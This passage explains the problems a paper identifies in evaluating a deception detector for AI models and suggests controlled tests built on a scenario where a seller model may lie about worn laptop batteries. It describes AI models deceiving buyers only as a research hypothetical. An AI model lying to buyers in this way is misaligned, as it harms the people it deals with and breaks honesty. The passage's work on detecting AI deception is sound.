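When the seller is a language model, labeling it deceptive can be doubtful even in a staged test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes three problems. A model may have learned a misleading phrase as a reflex, without considering what anyone will believe, much as a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden. A model that testers have told to play a crooked seller may just be playing the role. And a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so that it says false things it takes to be true.

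The role-playing problem matters least to a purchasing agent, because an owner who instructs a sales agent to cheat is exploitative even if the model treats the sale as a role to play. Testers can investigate the other two problems by changing one fact at a time. They can check that the seller knows the laptop batteries are worn by asking about them in a setting where it has no reason to lie. They can then run the sale twice, once with a buyer who can't inspect the laptops and once with a buyer who already has the battery report. If the seller lies only to the buyer who can't inspect them, it is probably responding to what the buyer knows. If it tells both buyers the batteries are new, it may just be repeating a phrase that sells laptops.
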